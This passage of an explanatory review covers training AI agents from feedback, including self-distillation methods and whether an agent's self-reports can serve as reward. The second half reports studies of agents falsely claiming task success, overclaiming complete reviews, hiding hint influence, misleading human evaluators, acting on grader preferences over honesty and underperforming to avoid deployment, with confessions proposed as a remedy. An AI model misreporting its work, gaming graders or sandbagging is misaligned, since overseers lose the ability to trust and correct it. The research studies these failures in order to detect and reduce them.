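If the self-teacher is bad at using critiques, one could train it to use them better. SDPO doesn't do this, even when its self-teacher slowly follows the agent. In May 2026, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, tracked how well feedback separated good attempts from bad ones during training on programming questions. They scored each attempt $y$ by how much the feedback $C$ raised its probability:

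$$\tilde{r} = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x, C)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the task, $q$ is the self-teacher, $\pi$ is the agent and $\beta$ is a constant. Under SDPO, the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect attempts soon shrank, leaving the agent with less and less to learn. Part of that is a natural result of success, since an agent that has absorbed a critique gains less from reading it again.

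Variational Policy Distillation (VPD) alternates between two kinds of update. The first trains the self-teacher to score successful attempts above a moving threshold and failed ones below it. For example, if the self-teacher still scores the failed candle attempt highly when its context includes "the second candle belongs in the drawer", this update lowers the score. The second trains the agent to learn from the self-teacher, as in SDPO. The same network is both self-teacher and agent, and it gets one update of the first kind for every five of the second.

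| Task and feedback, 8-billion-parameter model | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, with error messages and failed tests | 45.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Science questions, with a successful attempt | 73.1% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| Science questions, with the model's own critiques | | 74.9% | 78.1% |

The result in the last row is encouraging for critiques because it required neither a stronger critic nor a successful attempt to copy. But the first exercise needs a reliable signal of success or failure, and it increases training time by 30% to 55%. Results are also sensitive to the balance between the exercises. A smaller model averaged 74.3% on the science questions with one self-teacher update in five, 70.2% when the two exercises alternated equally, and 69.3% with one self-teacher update in ten.

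SDPO collapsed in mathematics and with models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. VPD only delayed the decline in both cases, and GRPO did best. Li and colleagues suspect that flawed feedback does more harm in mathematics, where one wrong step invalidates a derivation, and that models without instruction training can't interpret feedback.

### Settled and disputed findings

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, August 2026) reviews self-distillation in mathematics and lists three results as established. The first is that giving the self-teacher extra information helps only if the agent can work out that information for itself when deployed. The two-drawer example meets this condition as long as the agent still looks inside the drawers.

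Average scores can also hide a loss of variety. In work by Nicolicioiu and colleagues that the review cites, self-distillation raised a model's average success from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

The remaining claim, that the full reference solution transfers worst of all the kinds of text tested, looks less secure. Elsewhere the review ranks the final answer worst, although Kaur and colleagues found that the answer alone did less harm than a full solution. A month later, Zhang and colleagues got the largest gain in their main test from a polished full solution. The review's evidence for aligned critiques comes from Kara and Ersoy's 30 problems.

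Robert and Qader list several open questions, including which words should get the most weight and whether self-distillation erases more of a model's earlier skills than GRPO does. They know of no study that compares answers, solutions, plans and critiques in one self-distillation experiment. It is also unclear how fast the self-teacher should change. Hübotter and colleagues got their best results with one that slowly followed the agent. Kim and colleagues did better with a frozen one, and suggest that a moving self-teacher becomes more confident along with the agent and then trains it to be even more confident.

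Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and from mathematics, with some from programming and science. Robert and Qader write that agents that use tools face the same tensions, but they don't cover that work. They draw on robotics, where the question is older. In one project, a driving program that had the exact road layout taught another that had only a camera, which worked because the camera image contained the information the teacher used. Weihs and colleagues showed the opposite case, where a teacher acts on information its student can't obtain and the student provably ends up with a poor policy.

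In the agent experiments from the previous section, SDPO failed on customer-service tasks when it had the correct answers. Leakage could explain this, but the experiment didn't test for it. LoCD did better on household tasks, and it rewrites only the faulty part of an attempt, much as an aligned critique does. Kaur and colleagues likewise suggest short hints for agents with long tasks, and they mention that the developers of Composer 2.5, a coding model, already train it this way. Their experiments covered only mathematics and number puzzles, where a model can't check facts by interacting with an environment.

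## Can the agent's own account of its actions be used as feedback?

The agent's own account of the candle attempt is the easiest text to get, and it may contain information that nobody else has. An outside judge can see that candle 2 ended up on the shelf, but not why. The agent might have mistaken the shelf for the drawer, lost track of the word "two", or concluded that the drawer was full. Each mistake needs a different critique, and only the agent has direct access to the cause.

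However, the agent's reward depends on the judge's verdict. If the judge relies on the agent's account, the agent earns the same reward for writing "I have put both candles in the drawer" whether or not it is true, and writing the sentence is much easier than finding and storing two candles.

### Claims about events and claims about reasons

An agent might write, "The drawer was full, so I put the second candle on the shelf." Anyone who opens the drawer can check whether it was full. That doesn't show whether the full drawer was the reason, because the agent might have chosen the shelf anyway.

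An agent's account can be faithful to what happened without being faithful to the agent's real reasons. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) uses "faithful" in the first sense, calling an agent's reasoning unfaithful if it contradicts the observations, invents progress or misrepresents the task. Most research on the faithfulness of models' reasoning is about whether it reflects the model's real reasons, which is much harder to test.

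### How often agents misreport what happened

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the candle task. Its agents work in simulated houses, see only camera images, and aren't told whether a command worked. They should end each attempt with a report, such as "success", "fail" or "open", which a program compares with the true state of the house. The table gives shares of 1,000 attempts for four of the models.

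| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and reported correctly | Made a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% |

Across the ten models in the main analysis, 65% to 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Either the models misjudged the situation badly or they used the report to end the attempt, and the test can't tell which. Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agents when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points, partly because more attempts ended without any report.

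In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files, and used the tool records to check which files each agent had opened. The test was lenient, since one distinctive line from a file was enough for the file to count as opened. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Lack of information can't explain these results, because the agent's context contained the evidence against its claim.

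Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to be demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general.

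In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. Of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to set up a database and said that the missing tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. A judge that checked only whether the agent had made the edit would have accepted the claim.

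### How often stated reasons leave out the real ones

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are accurate by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as an answer the user seems to favour, and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the answer changes, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

In a 2025 experiment of this kind by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. The models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9% of the time.

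Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning traces and the final answers. About 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. This matters for feedback because users often read only an agent's closing message. The percentages are approximate, since three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Most influences on an agent are less obvious, and come from emails, notes or web pages that it opens while working. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, putting the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to write that it was adapting to the user if the information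 came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. By analogy, a household agent might read in an old message that its owner likes candles on shelves, and put them there without mentioning the message.

Even an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the stated reason was the cause. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared what models wrote about a cue with the effects of altering activity inside the network. The correlation was close to zero, but the experiment had only 30 usable cases, too few to settle the question.

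All this might suggest that self-explanations are worthless, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show that they aren't. They asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model makes a decision, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model then predicts the first one's decision about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

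$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. The 18 models tested scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations of the same decisions written by other models, even stronger ones. This supports the idea that an agent has information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

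But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men with the four women in the other lane, it swerved. So explanations are informative on average, but a training program that treats every explanation as accurate will sometimes use an invented reason as feedback.

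### What training does to the account

*Gaming the Judge* found that judges that can read an agent's reasoning may accept failed attempts because of how that reasoning is worded. This leads to wrong scores in a one-off evaluation, but in training the agent can also learn to cause these false positives, which do the most damage while the agent is weak.

In an early demonstration with human judges, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. A model trained on people's judgements supplied the reward for answers. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because pilot evaluators had relied on simple tests. New evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

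After training, people approved the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. With a reward designed for the question task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For incorrect programs, the share rose by 18.3 points. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

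*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* examines whether training also teaches a model to act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. This conflict matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that everyone else agreed with it.

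Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader preferred completion | Broke it when the grader preferred honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted the grader would favor. During training, the models also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader on neutral matters of programming style, though the increase varied between tests. These were intermediate versions of o3, so the percentages don't describe the released model.

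The experiment measures behaviour because reading the models' reasoning would not have been enough. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. They cite an Anthropic test in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

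Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. When the later GPT-5.6 models left a file review incomplete, they still gave a misleading report 93.6% of the time. A household agent with the same tendency would write whatever it expected its judge to accept.

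Ignoring the agent's account when assigning reward doesn't make the account honest either. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs of a delivery task in which the agent's first try failed. In one run the agent apologised, and in the other it falsely claimed to have delivered the files. Both runs ended with the files delivered and earned full reward, because the checker tested only the final state. That reward was correct for the delivery, but it didn't favour the truthful message over the false one.

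### Rewarding honesty separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for honesty without penalizing it for admitting failure. After answering, the model receives a request for a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty and completeness, and the confession's score never affects the reward for the answer.

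A model can cheat on a task, keep the reward, and earn a second reward for admitting it in a confession. The judge that scores the confession doesn't need to know the right answer, so developers can use the method on ordinary training tasks. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this should work because telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a convincing lie. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking them earns more reward on average. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, but an honest one with evidence convinces it more often, honesty earns more reward in the confession.

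OpenAI tested this by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge scored the model's confessions about whether it had followed the instructions, but they still became more accurate, and by the end the model reported nearly all its violations.

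The model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This percentage is out of all cases, not just those with violations. If a model broke instructions in 20% of cases, this rate would mean that it concealed or overlooked 22% of its violations.

Most of the missed violations came from confusion. A household agent that mistakes the shelf for a drawer can't confess the error because it hasn't detected it, so confessions wouldn't correct that kind of error in Chen and colleagues' houses. They might help if agents report success merely to end an attempt.

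The method also seems better at revealing what a model did than why. In one of Barak and colleagues' tests, a model has a motive to answer badly on purpose, because scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. Training made the model's confessions look worse on this test. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. A monitor given the confession was often worse at detecting the influence of a hint or a bias than one given the model's reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases.

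A harder objection is that honesty is rewarded only if the judge accepts admissions more often than lies. If a judge misunderstood 5% of honest admissions but noticed only 1% of omissions, the agent would get more reward by saying nothing. The experiment with the weak judge doesn't test this, because miscounted words are easy to demonstrate once someone points them out. A better test would use a closed drawer that looks the same from outside whether it holds a bar of soap or a second candle.

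Rewarding the attempt and the confession separately also limits what developers can do with a confession. Suppose the judge wrongly accepted the candle attempt. The agent can admit the failure, or it can hide it and have a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge. Each illustrative total below is the reward for the attempt plus the expected reward for the confession.

| The agent's confession | Attempt keeps its reward | Attempt loses its reward if the agent admits failure |
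|---|---|---|
| Admits that candle 2 is on the shelf | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Hides it | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

Using the confession to correct the reward for that attempt again gives the agent a reason to hide what it did. Discarding attempts that contain confessions could have a similar effect, since the remaining data would favour agents that admit nothing. It is safer to use confessions to find the judge's weaknesses, fix them, and apply the repaired judge to new attempts whether or not the agent confesses.

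OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation to train the confessions. Lee, Chen and Korbak later trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave (*Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, 2026). This reduced GPT-4.1's rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%.

### Treating the account as a list of claims

The practical rule is therefore to treat an agent's account as a list of claims to check, and to base the reward on the results. For example, the candle agent might write, "I found both candles. The drawer was full after the first one, so I put the second on the shelf. The task is complete."

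| Claim | How to check it | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found both candles | The simulator's replies when it picked them up | Supported, so those steps can count as progress |
| The drawer was full | Open the drawer and look | None until someone has checked |
| The full drawer was the reason for using the shelf | Return to the state before step 19, make room in the drawer, and see what the agent does over several runs | A hypothesis about the policy, not evidence of success |
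| The task is complete | Compare the final state with the instruction | Contradicted, so the attempt fails |

The check on the third claim is a version of Mayne and colleagues' test. If the agent still uses the shelf when there is plenty of room in the drawer, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it switches to the drawer, the explanation correctly predicted the switch, though other factors may also have influenced the original choice. This check is rarely possible outside a simulator, and when it isn't possible, the agent's stated reason should not affect the reward.

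Software can check the other claims when good records exist. Yang and colleagues built a detector that splits a report into claims and compares each one with the record of the agent's work. It looks for the kinds of mismatch they had found in real reports, such as a test that passed on a different version of the program. It achieved a macro-F1 score of 93% on 419 reports, a measure that averages its performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same language model scored about 80% when it was only asked to find unfaithful claims. These reports came from programming sessions with detailed logs, whereas a robot's camera may not record what went into the drawer. A claim without evidence should count as unresolved, not as true.

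The agent's admissions of failure are worth checking first because they are easier to verify than its claims of success. A judge can confirm "I left the second candle on the shelf" by looking in one place, but to confirm "the task is complete" it has to check everything the instruction asked for.
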